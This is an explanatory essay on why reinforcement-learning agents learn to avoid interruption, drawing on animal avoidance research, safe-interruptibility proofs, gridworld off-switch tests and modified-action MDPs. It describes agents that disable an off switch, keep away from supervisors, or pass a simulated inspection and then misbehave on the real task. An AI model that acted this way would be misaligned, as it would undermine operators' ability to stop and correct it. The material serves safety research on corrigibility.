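Animals can avoid some dangers without having experienced them. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) point out in *Avoidance learning* that an animal's first encounter with a danger in nature may be fatal, leaving no chance to learn from it. People can learn to fear dogs by seeing someone else's fear or by hearing that dogs often attack. Mice and deer avoid places that smell of a predator's urine even if they have never met the predator. In these cases the danger may have struck ancestors or other people, and the information reached the individual by inheritance, observation or speech. An artificial agent needs such shortcuts less because it can fail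 thousands of times and start again.

How quickly an animal learns a preventive act depends heavily on whether its species tends to produce that act when afraid. Rats learn to avoid a shock much faster if they have to run than if they have to move their tails. The psychologist Robert Bolles explained such differences by proposing that fear limits an animal to the defences typical of its species, such as fleeing, freezing or fighting. A rat can still learn to avoid a shock by rearing up on a wheel, but this takes much longer than learning to run on it. Bolles's explanation was that other actions can appear only after the shock has punished the usual defences.

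### The puzzle of successful avoidance

In the early 1950s, the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to jump over a barrier when they saw a light that had come before an electric shock. Krypotos and colleagues describe a related experiment with a buzzer, in which Solomon and his co-workers taught dogs to jump and then repeatedly sounded the buzzer without a shock. That procedure usually reduces fear, but the dogs kept jumping at the buzzer long after the experimenters had permanently switched off the shock device.

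A dog that jumps in time avoids the shock but receives no food or other external reward. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, explain why this is a problem for theories that attribute learning to reward. Once avoidance succeeds, nothing obvious reinforces it any more, so it should quickly die out. *Safety out of control*, a paper on dopamine and defence, points out that shocks are absent at almost every moment of an animal's life, so it is unclear how the absence of one could reward a particular jump.

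Suppose that after episode 8 the designers remove the checkpoint's power to stop anyone. Walking is now worth 10 and the lever 9, but the checkpoint agent pulls the lever every time, so its estimate for walking stays at 2.5. If its estimate for the lever has reached 9 and it sometimes walks at random, five safe walks will raise its estimate for walking above the lever's. An agent that walked once in every 50 episodes would keep favoring the lever for about 250 episodes after the threat was gone.

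Orval Mowrer's *two-factor theory*, proposed in 1947, used fear to explain the reinforcement. The animal first learns to fear the warning signal because a shock follows it, as in Pavlov's conditioning. It then learns to jump because jumping gets it away from the signal and reduces its fear. That relief is the reward, and avoiding the shock is just a by-product. This explains how a non-event can reinforce behaviour, because the fall in fear does happen. The theory has more trouble explaining why the jumping persists. When the signal keeps coming without a shock, the fear should fade, and so should the jumping. In the buzzer experiment, the fear treatment did not stop the jumping.

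Other experiments used no warning signal. In *Negative reinforcement as shock-frequency reduction* (1966), Herrnstein and Hineline gave rats shocks at random times, and a response could only lower the overall rate of shocks. They obtained learning curves from 15 of their 16 rats. Responding rose quickly in some rats and slowly or after a delay in others. They proposed that a lower shock rate may be enough to establish avoidance. On this view, a rat doesn't need to fear a signal. Its behaviour could also outlast the danger for a while, because a rat that responds constantly rarely experiences the shock rate that would follow if it stopped.

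Defenders of two-factor theory replied that signals can come from the animal itself. If shocks come at regular intervals, the time since the last one can become frightening, as Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary* notes. Random shocks weaken this reply, because a rat cannot use elapsed time to predict the next one. But the rat can feel that it has just responded, and because fewer shocks follow that feeling, it could work as a safety signal. Baron and Perone (2001), in *Explaining avoidance*, still regard two-factor theory as viable, partly because it draws attention to such stimuli. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that avoidance doesn't need a signal from the experimenter than that it needs no signal at all.

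A lower shock rate may not be necessary either. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, a web summary of learning research, describes experiments in which animals learned to press a bar even though pressing did not change when the next shock came and only delayed later ones. A learner that discounts the future would do the same, because delayed shocks count for less even if their number stays the same.

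Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed a cognitive theory in 1973, in which the animal learns to expect a shock if it doesn't jump and no shock if it does. Each successful jump confirms the second expectation and leaves the first untested, so the animal can keep jumping after its fear has gone. Krypotos and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't explain how expectation and fear are related, and so doesn't explain why fear returns when an experimenter blocks the jump. The theory also assumes that the animal predicts the shock, which a value-based learner doesn't need to do.

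### How temporal differences explain persistence

Reinforcement learning has a version of Mowrer's two factors in *actor–critic* methods. The critic learns the values of states, and the actor learns which action to take in each state. Both learn from the prediction error. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* explains that a change in predicted reward or punishment can drive this learning even when neither arrives.

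Suppose that early shocks have lowered the value of the warning signal to −8, and that the far side of the barrier has a value of 0. If the animal jumps, and we ignore discounting and the effort of jumping, the prediction error is

δ = 0 + 0 − (−8) = +8

No shock or reward has occurred, but the error is as large as an unexpected reward of 8 would produce, and the actor becomes more likely to jump. This corresponds to the relief in Mowrer's theory and fits Kim and colleagues' proposal that avoiding harm is itself a reward.

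Unlike Mowrer's theory, the actor–critic method can explain how an animal goes on jumping when its fear has nearly gone, as the dogs did. As the animal jumps more reliably, safety follows the signal more often, so the critic raises the signal's value towards 0 and the prediction error from jumping shrinks. In Mowrer's theory, jumping then loses the fear reduction that reinforced it, but in the actor–critic method a prediction error of zero leaves the actor unchanged, with a strong tendency to jump.

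Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, describe a temporal-difference model that Moutoussis and other co-workers published in 2008. It represents a trial as a series of states that an animal passes through over time. A light comes on in state 1, and an animal that stays where it is receives a shock in state 6. It can jump a barrier to safety at any point before then, for a small penalty. After several shocks, low values have spread back from state 6 to the earlier states, and the model learns to jump in state 1. From then on it seldom reaches the later states, so if the experimenter turns off the shock, the model has little chance to learn that it is gone, and the values of those states stay low.

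In one experiment, rodents could not escape at first, and a shock followed the light after about 10 seconds. The experimenters then made the jump available and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the rodents jumped sooner and sooner, although there were no longer any shocks to prevent. The model can explain this by the values the rodents had learned earlier. Each jump took them from a low-value state to a safe one, and that improvement reinforced jumping.

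After 270 trials, the rodents had stopped jumping and were staying in place past the time when the shock used to come. In the model, this happens because avoidance is imperfect. An animal that jumps a little late, say in state 3, finds that nothing bad happens there. The value of state 3 rises, so the animal lingers there more often, and its jumps come later and later until they stop. An experimenter can speed up this process by blocking the jump, which forces the animal through all six states without a shock. In simulations, blocking only had to weaken the learned aversion enough for the model to begin staying in place and learn the rest from its own experience.

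Therapists use a similar method, *exposure with response prevention*, for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients gradually enter a situation they fear and hold back from whatever they normally do to keep themselves safe. Moutoussis and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the slow decline in the rodents' jumping does not seem to occur in psychiatric disorders. Avoidance can greatly slow the correction of a false fear, but they argue that by itself it cannot explain why anxiety grows. Let p be the probability that a person gives to a situation being safe, and h the chance that a dangerous one would pass without harm. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, changes p after a visit without harm to

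p / (p + h(1 − p))

This is larger than p whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1 and h is below 1. With p at 10 percent and h at 50 percent, one harmless visit raises p to about 18 percent. A person who sometimes fails to avoid a harmless situation should therefore become less anxious over time.

Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that some anxious people see a harmless visit to a place they fear as a near-disaster. Someone who fears ridicule in coffee shops might leave one without being ridiculed and conclude that she only just escaped it. Her fear can then grow because she is learning from an imagined outcome. The checkpoint agent could not learn this way, since it updates using only the rewards it receives and its stored values. *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* reports evidence that both a model-based system and a habit system can control people's avoidance.

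## Do on-policy and off-policy learners differ in avoiding interruption?

In the checkpoint example, the stop was an ordinary event in the environment. An operator can also stop a machine by replacing its action, as a driving instructor does with a second brake pedal. Two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, respond differently to this kind of stop. Sarsa is *on-policy*, meaning it learns the value of the behaviour it actually follows, while Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it learns the value of the best available policy even when the agent is doing something else. If the checkpoint replaces the agent's action, Sarsa learns to pull the lever and Q-learning learns not to.

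### The robot that stays indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. The outdoor job has a higher reward because it matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and the robot gets no reward. The outdoor job therefore earns an average reward of only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

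The designers set the reward correctly. They still want the robot to go outside, and they are willing to fetch it when it rains. But the robot's experience mixes the task with the rescues, so its learned values reflect both. The same learning process could teach a robot to disable its stop button if it were able to.

Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a compensating reward when someone interrupts it, to cancel the bias. In the warehouse, an extra reward of 1 for each trip that ends in a shutdown would bring the value of going outside back to 1. The 2016 paper keeps the rewards the same and changes what the agent does during an interruption, so that the stop looks like an action the agent chose.

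### Interruption as an imposed policy

An interruption scheme in the paper has three parts. A function I(s) gives 1 if the conditions for an interruption hold in state s, for example because the robot is at the edge of a cliff or an operator has sent a signal, and 0 if they don't. (It can also give a probability in between.) An interruption policy, π_INT, determines what the agent does while interrupted, such as stepping back or standing still. The number θ is the probability that the agent obeys when the conditions hold. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's own policy would choose action a in state s, the probability that it actually takes that action is

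θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

θ is part of the agent's software. Orseau and Armstrong stress that it does not describe how often anyone presses the button. With θ at 0.9, the agent would disregard one press in ten. The checkpoint will show why their proofs need this strange feature.

An agent's own policy is *safely interruptible* if past interruptions leave no lasting bias in it. More exactly, the criterion is how much reward that policy would collect, starting from whatever situations the interrupted agent ends up in, if nobody ever interrupted it again. As training goes on, this amount must approach what the best possible policy would collect. This must hold for any choice of I and π_INT, with some sequence of θ that rises towards 1. The warehouse robot meets the criterion if its own policy is still to go outside, however often rain has cut its trips short.

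"Safely" has a narrow meaning here. An agent can meet the definition even if its task is harmful, its reward is poorly chosen, or it does not help an operator reach the button.

### Two update rules

Both algorithms keep a table of action values. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Each algorithm then replaces Q(s, a) with a mixture of the old value and a new estimate:

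| Algorithm | New value of Q(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′] |
| Sarsa | (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is the action the agent takes next |

As before, α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. The rules differ only in how the next state is valued. Q-learning uses the value of the best action there, whatever the agent goes on to do, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes. The name Sarsa lists the items used in one update: state, action, reward, state, action.

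The on-policy and off-policy rules give different results when the agent explores at random or when an operator overrides it. If the agent always took the action with the highest value, the results would be the same.

### The checkpoint with an override

Suppose the checkpoint now replaces the agent's action "go on" with "exit" in half of all episodes, which ends the episode with a score of 0. Everything else stays the same, so reaching the goal still earns 10, or 9 after pulling the lever.

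The table now has two entries for the working checkpoint, one for going on and one for exiting, and each changes only when the agent executes that action. Going on always leads to the goal, so its value rises to 10, while the value of exiting stays at 0. Both algorithms learn both values correctly. In the earlier version, the failures lowered the value of going on itself, because the agent had gone on and received no reward.

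The algorithms differ in what they pass back to the start. Q-learning passes back the higher of the two values, 10. Sarsa passes back 10 in half the episodes and 0 in the other half, for an average of 5.

| Algorithm | Checkpoint: go on | Checkpoint: exit | Start: walk | Start: pull lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Sarsa | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The two rules can produce different estimates after a single episode. Suppose the agent has learned both checkpoint values, its estimate for walking is 8, and the learning rate is 0.5. It walks, and the checkpoint forces it to exit. Q-learning raises the estimate for walking to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, while Sarsa lowers it to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.

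Each algorithm approaches these values after long training with a learning rate that shrinks over time. Early on, Q-learning can favour the lever too. If a Q-learner went through the first seven episodes of the earlier example, with the stops now working as overrides, its estimates would be 3.75 for walking and 4.13 for the lever, so it would pull the lever in episode 8. Only further exploratory walks would raise the estimate for walking above that for the lever. If a designer ended exploration at that point, the Q-learner would disable its checkpoint.

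The Q-learner must also get through the checkpoint sometimes, so θ has to stay below 1 during training. If the override always succeeded, the agent would never execute "go on" there, and the value of going on would stay at its starting value of 0. The Q-learner would then pull the lever instead of walking. If the override succeeded 99 percent of the time, the value of going on would still reach 10, but the agent would need about 50 times as many walks as it would at 50 percent.

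### What the theorems guarantee

Orseau and Armstrong prove their results for environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Rewards must be bounded, and learning rates must shrink slowly enough for the agent to finish learning. Even with the interruptions, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, while the share of exploratory moves in its own policy falls towards zero. The probability θ reaches 1 only in the limit.

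"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that, under these conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible (Theorem 14) but Sarsa is not (Theorem 15), and that a slightly altered version of Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible (Theorem 17).

One schedule that satisfies the conditions sets the exploration rate at 1/√n and θ at 1 − 1/√n, where n counts the agent's visits to a state. After 100 visits the agent obeys 90 percent of interruptions in that state, and after 10,000 visits it obeys 99 percent. If an operator tries to interrupt on every visit, the chance that the agent ignores the interruption and explores is 1/√n × 1/√n, or 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops trying new actions in that state. If the chance shrank as 1/n², the sum would stay below 2, and the agent could stop exploring while its values were still wrong.

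The schedule is poorly suited to an emergency stop. A robot approaching a cliff should obey on the first visit, but the theorems require that it occasionally disobey. They also assume that the agent can always return to where it was, which is false if the robot can fall off the cliff and be unable to climb back. Orseau and Armstrong mention irreversible harm as one reason to want interruptions, but their guarantee for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa does not cover environments where such harm can happen. They leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

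### The two-state counterexample

Orseau and Armstrong use an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 to show how an agent can fail the definition. In state 1, the agent can take action b for a reward of 0.9 and stay there, or take action a for a reward of 1 and move to state 2. In state 2, action a again earns 1, but the operators can interrupt the agent and force it to take action b, which earns 0 there.

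Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a. It earns 1 at every step, for a total of

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

Now suppose the agent obeys interruptions at least half the time. Starting in state 1, it earns 1 at the first step. At the second step it is in state 2 and earns at most 0.5 on average, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Even without interruptions, the remaining steps add at most 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, so the total is at most 1.75. An agent that stays in state 1 and keeps taking b earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and is never interrupted.

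An agent that maximizes the reward it will actually receive therefore stays in state 1. If the interruptions stopped, it would collect 1.8 when it could get 2. This 0.2 shortfall does not shrink with more training, so the agent is not safely interruptible. Sarsa behaves this way because the values it learns include the effect of the interruptions. The agent has no button to disable. Much like the robot that stays indoors, it avoids interruption just by keeping away from the place where it happens.

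### One change to Sarsa

After each step, ordinary Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent executes next, even if an operator imposed it. Safe Sarsa instead uses the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not the agent gets to execute it.

Under its own policy, the agent would nearly always go on at the checkpoint. When the override forces it to exit, Safe Sarsa still updates its estimates with the value of going on, so the value of walking approaches 10 and exceeds that of the lever. Safe Sarsa learns the value of the policy that the agent would follow if left alone, including its exploratory mistakes, whereas Q-learning searches for the action with the highest value.

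Safe Sarsa is still usually described as on-policy, but like Q-learning, it ignores interruptions. This was an early sign that whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy does not predict how it responds to overrides, as Langlois and Everitt (2021) later concluded in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*.

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every algorithm can be repaired so easily, and they name policy search as a doubtful case. The simple policy-gradient method from the checkpoint example is hard to repair this way because it learns only from whole-episode scores, and walking scores 5 on average whether or not the stop is an override. The method keeps no separate entry for the forced action, so there is nothing to swap.

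### An ideal planner that can be interrupted

Q-learning and Sarsa work from stored values, and a more capable agent that plans ahead might still learn to avoid interruption. Orseau and Armstrong address this possibility with an idealized agent that no real computer could run. The agent has a list of every deterministic environment that a computer program could describe. At each stage, it finds the first environment on the list that fits everything observed so far and follows the best policy for that environment. From time to time it explores at random for a while, in case a wrong environment still fits.

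They prove that this agent is safely interruptible in a weaker sense: its average shortfall over time goes to zero, although it may still do badly at particular moments. An interruption does not contradict the agent's model of the world, because each environment on the list specifies only what follows from an action, not which actions the agent will take. The agent plans as if it will follow its own policy from now on.

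So planning at run time does not by itself make an agent resist interruption. The drawback is again that the agent becomes obedient only slowly. In the proof, θ is 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t, so with natural logarithms the agent would still disregard about 7 percent of interruptions after a million steps.

Sometimes operators want an agent to prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an hour-long interruption every night at 2 a.m. The agent should not resist it, but it should arrange its work so that the pause does little damage, perhaps by putting down a heavy box at 1:55. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted again has no reason to do this. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

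### The off-switch test

The theorems concern learners that store values in a table, but most reinforcement learning now uses neural networks. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of whether the difference carries over to neural networks, using agents that moved around small grids one cell at a time. In the off-switch grid, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow corridor with an interruption tile. An agent that entered the tile had a 50 percent chance of getting stuck there until the episode ended. It could prevent this by first stepping on a button, but that made its route longer.

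Reaching the goal earned 50 points, each step subtracted 1 point, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps, so a stuck agent finished with −100. An agent that skipped the button would get stuck in half its episodes and average below −25, even if it reached the goal almost immediately in the others. An agent that pressed the button could reliably reach the goal and keep most of the 50 points.

The researchers also gave each grid a second score, hidden from the agent, to measure what they really wanted. In this grid, it equalled the reward in episodes without an interruption. By that score, the detour to the button wastes steps. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) write in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that they always want the agent to pass the tile and risk the interruption.

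Leike and colleagues trained A2C, an on-policy actor–critic method, and Rainbow, an off-policy method that builds on Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. They trained each for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds and removed the worst quarter of the runs, leaving 15 per algorithm. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went straight down the corridor, as the theory predicts for Q-learning.

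Rainbow's result depended on which move it learned from. When the tile interrupted the agent, the tile replaced a move left, towards the goal, with a move up, which left the agent in place. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the move that was executed. With that change, a stuck agent learns only that moving up on that tile wastes a step. The values of moving left and of entering the corridor stay high.

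Without the change, when the agent proposes to go on at the checkpoint and the override makes it exit, the learner records that it went on and scored 0. Half of the recorded attempts to go on then end in failure, so the value of going on falls to 5. That is now the highest value at the checkpoint, and Q-learning passes it back to the start. Walking is worth 5 and the lever is worth 9, so the Q-learner pulls the lever. An off-policy rule keeps overrides from distorting the learned values only if the learner's records separate what the agent proposed from what it did.

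Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several successive steps before using its stored estimates, which speeds up learning. Leike and colleagues also limited this to one step, to avoid what they call partial on-policy behaviour. At the checkpoint, a two-step version of Q-learning would credit walking with the agent's score at the following step, which is 10 or 0 depending on the override, so walking would again average 5. A designer who switched on this common speed-up could therefore bring back the avoidance by accident.

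The test is limited evidence about on-policy and off-policy learning in general, because A2C and Rainbow differ in many other ways and the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The researchers also removed the worst runs. If they ranked runs by reward, they probably dropped any A2C runs that never found the button, which would make A2C's button-pressing look more consistent than it was. This could not have hidden button-pressing by Rainbow, because pressing the button would have earned more reward.

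Another grid in the same suite gives a cleaner comparison. An agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, after which 90 percent of its moves are exploratory and it takes much longer to reach the gold. Leike and colleagues ran Rainbow with its usual Q-learning update and again with a Sarsa update, changing nothing else. The Sarsa version learned to avoid the whisky, while the Q-learning version drank it. Q-learning bases the value of the state after drinking on the best moves available there, and the best move is still to walk straight to the gold.

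The same property that makes Q-learning indifferent to the off switch also prevents it from accounting for its own drunkenness. Designers want a learner to disregard an operator's override but take account of damage to its own control. The update rule treats both as actions that the agent's policy did not choose. In the suite's lava test, which changed the layout after training, both A2C and Rainbow did badly.

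### Why deleting the interrupted episodes can backfire

Discarding every episode that contains an interruption doesn't always solve this problem. It would work at the checkpoint, where only the successful walks would remain and walking would be worth 10. But *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post on LessWrong, gives an example in which discarding them makes the agent choose worse actions and run into more interruptions.

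Without discounting, action b in the example is worth 1/2 and action a is worth 1/3. Action a leads to one of two branches, and the agent cannot control which. The first yields 2/3, and the second yields less, which brings the average down to 1/3. Operators interrupt the agent every time it enters the second branch. If the designer deletes those episodes, the only remaining episodes for action a are those that yield 2/3. The agent then prefers a to b, so it enters the second branch more often and operators have to interrupt it more often.

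A car learning to choose between two roads could go wrong the same way. Suppose that half the trips on the mountain road meet ice, and a safety driver takes over whenever they do. If those trips are deleted, the mountain road appears free of ice. The post adds that the bias remains when interruptions are very frequent rather than certain, so letting a few icy trips through does not necessarily remove it.

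### When several learners adapt to one another

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car can therefore earn more by following too closely, because the small penalty for closeness is less than the reward it lost when Adam braked.

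Nobody has tampered with Adam's brake pedal, and his car would still respond to it. But when he sees snow, he can't slow down without risking a collision. Bob never interrupts his own car, so a rule that makes each car ignore its own interruptions would not have prevented this.

The earlier definition of safe interruptibility compares an agent with the best possible policy. This is hard to apply to several learners, because the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and their behavior may never stabilize. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look at single updates. Their definition, *dynamic safe interruptibility*, requires that the agents keep exploring every state and every combination of actions, and that the probability of each possible update, given the current values, the state and the action taken, does not depend on θ.

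El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Q-learners satisfy this if they are *joint action learners*, which keep a value for every combination of actions by all the agents. *Independent learners*, which keep values only for their own actions, do not satisfy it.

The proof of failure uses a simple game. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Suppose that B currently prefers 1 and explores at random with probability ε, and that interruptions force B to play 1 with probability θ. When A plays 0, it earns the reward only if B also plays 0, which happens with probability

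(ε/2) × (1 − θ)

With ε at 0.2, A's choice of 0 earns a reward 10 percent of the time without interruptions and 1 percent of the time when θ is 0.9. An independent learner averages the rewards it gets for playing 0 into a single value, so that value depends on how often someone interrupts B. A joint action learner has separate entries for "both play 0" and "A plays 0, B plays 1", with values of 1 and 0 whatever θ is.

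The joint table grows quickly, since ten agents with four actions each have more than a million combinations of actions in every state. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a fix for independent learners that doesn't require this table. Every agent receives a signal at each step indicating whether any agent was interrupted. If the learners discard the interrupted steps, they also meet the condition for safe interruptibility.

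This deletion removes different data from the one that went wrong on the mountain road. The safety driver there took over because of the ice, so the deleted trips were the ones with bad results. In the cars' setting, an interruption changes which actions the agents take, and the result then follows from those actions as usual. Whether a step is discarded depends on the state and the actions but, given those, not on how the step turned out, so the remaining steps are a fair sample of what happens when nobody interrupts. The proof also treats each step separately, whereas the designer on the mountain road deleted whole trips.

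Interruptions can change the behaviour that learners settle into, even when the learners satisfy the definition. When operators keep pushing agents towards certain states and actions, those get more updates than others. If the agents could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, the extra updates may affect which one they reach. The proofs also cover only learners that store their values in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a neural network could overfit the states into which interruptions push the agents, and they suggest training more often on experiences from long after the last interruption.

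## What decides whether a learner avoids interruption?

Whether a learner avoids an override depends on whether its training objective accounts for the reward lost to the override. Whether the learner is on-policy or off-policy does not reliably predict this, because Safe Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides. Langlois and Everitt worked out which common objectives account for the lost reward, then tested their answers by experiment.

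### The policy as written and the policy as executed

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards and the discount factor. The model assumes that whatever action the policy selects is the action that happens. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption by adding one more item:

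P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the extended model a *modified-action Markov decision process*. The policy as written, π, is the *virtual policy*, and the policy as executed is the *empirical policy*. At the checkpoint, an agent's virtual policy might be to always go on, while its empirical policy is to go on half the time and exit the other half.

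The new item can represent a stop button, a rule that forbids certain actions, or a worn motor that sometimes fails to respond. Because it can also depend on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, by contrast, the chance of an override did not depend on the agent's policy.

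A learner could escape an override by changing its surroundings, for example by disabling the switch, hiding from the supervisor or keeping away from places where overrides happen. Langlois and Everitt call an objective's tendency to favour this an *adversarial state incentive*. A learner could also end up with a policy that doesn't trigger the override, such as a network that looks harmless to an inspector. They call the tendency to favour this an *adversarial policy incentive*. Despite their names, both incentives concern only which policies score highest under an objective, so they can apply to a learner that doesn't represent the supervisor.

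### Four objectives

A delivery robot can illustrate how the objectives differ. The robot can take a detour for a reward of 5, or go to a bridge and cross it fast for 10 or slowly for 6. A supervisor reads the robot's policy before each crossing. If the policy's probability of crossing fast is above 90 percent, the supervisor stops the robot nine times out of ten, and the robot earns 0 when stopped.

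*Reward maximization* means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward from the actions that really happen. Evolution strategies pursue this objective by trying many slightly different policies, measuring the total reward of each and moving towards the ones that did best, without using any information about what happened along the way. This search favours anything that raises the total, so it can lead to either kind of escape. The best policy for the robot is to cross fast exactly 90 percent of the time and slowly otherwise, which averages 9.6 and never triggers the supervisor.

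*Bellman optimality* is the objective of Q-learning. It requires every action value to satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average over next states s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′)

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The policy then takes the action with the highest value. P_A does not appear anywhere in the equation, so no override can change the solution. This extends the 2016 result on Q-learning to overrides that depend on the policy. The robot learns that crossing fast is worth 10, always tries to do it, and averages 1. Neither incentive is present, so the robot keeps running into the supervisor.

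*Virtual policy value* uses the next action that the agent's own policy would choose, in place of the best one:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average of Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π

Langlois and Everitt call this algorithm Virtual Sarsa, and it works like Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa. P_A is again missing from the equation. As the learner explores less, it draws the highest-valued action from π more often, so the algorithm arrives at the same values as Q-learning. A robot trained with it also heads for the bridge and tries to cross fast.

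*Empirical policy value* has the same equation, except that a′ comes from the executed policy, P_A. It is the objective of Empirical Sarsa, which is ordinary Sarsa learning from the executed actions. The value of arriving at the bridge includes the supervisor's stops, so it is only 1, and the robot takes the detour for 5. If the robot arrives at the bridge anyway, it still tries to cross fast, because it compares what each action earns when executed and ignores the chance that the supervisor will replace its current action. The objective therefore creates a state incentive but no policy incentive.

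| Objective | Algorithm | Favours changing the environment to escape? | Favours shaping the policy to escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Without overrides, all four objectives lead to the same best policies, so a designer who only tests a learner undisturbed can't tell them apart.

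Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa reach these solutions if they store values in a table and keep trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa does so only if a solution exists. In one of their examples, an override replaces one action only when the policy takes it with probability 1. That action has the highest value when its probability is below 1, but at probability 1 its value drops to −0.8, while another action is worth 2. No policy is consistent with its own values, so the learner has no solution to converge to.

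### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt ran the four algorithms on slightly changed versions of Leike and colleagues' off-switch and whisky grids. They report 15 training runs per algorithm and 100 million steps, although an appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps. For each trained policy, they recorded whether the agent, at its first choice, was more likely than not to head towards the button in the off-switch grid or the whisky in the whisky grid.

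| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what a designer would want in both grids. The model uses P_A to represent both the interruption tile and the whisky, because each replaces moves that the agent chose, so its equations don't distinguish an operator's legitimate stop from damage to the agent. An algorithm that includes P_A in its values has an incentive both to press the button and to avoid the whisky, and one that leaves P_A out has neither incentive.

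The two versions of Sarsa are the best evidence against the on-policy rule. Both learn the value of the policy they are currently following, yet they behaved in opposite ways in both grids. Their updates differ only in where the next action comes from, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one between A2C and Rainbow. When the agent's actions are overridden, "the policy the agent is following" can mean either the virtual policy or the empirical policy, and an on-policy learner can use either.

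The whisky result depends on how the drink works. In Langlois and Everitt's version, the drink mixed random moves into the agent's policy from outside, whereas in the original grid it raised the agent's own exploration rate. Virtual Sarsa draws its next action from its own policy, including the exploration, so it would probably have learned to avoid the original whisky.

The off-switch result for Virtual Sarsa is less steady than the table suggests. Langlois and Everitt saw individual runs alternate between disabling the switch and leaving it alone. They think this was probably because they used a fixed learning rate in this grid. They had chosen it because, with the shrinking rate in their proofs, the disadvantage of a permanent interruption spread extremely slowly to the values of earlier states.

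In another experiment, a supervisor tested the agent's policy in simulation before the real task. Only evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and misbehave in the real task.

### When a stop is an ordinary event

A designer can get the right behaviour in both grids from one algorithm by recording the two disturbances differently. Suppose the whisky grid's log records the move the agent chose instead of the move that was executed. After drinking, the agent chooses to go right but often ends up further left, which the learner treats like a slippery floor. Q-learning then gives the states after drinking a low value, so the agent avoids the whisky. If the off-switch grid's log still records the executed move, the same algorithm learns to leave the switch alone.

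*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that the methods of 2016 and 2021 depend on treating modifications as internal to the agent, not imposed by the environment. Many real stops are imposed by the environment. If the operators of the checkpoint cut the agent's power as it goes on, nobody has substituted another action, so the log records that the agent went on and scored 0. The value of going on falls to 5, just as it does when the designer logs an override under the action the agent proposed, and the Q-learning agent pulls the lever.

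The designer could keep Q-learning indifferent to the power cut by recording it as a separate action, "shut down", that the operator chose. The value of going on would then stay at 10. The designer could also drop the step with the power cut from training, unless the operators cut the power when the agent is about to fail, because dropping it would then hide the failures, as on the icy mountain road.

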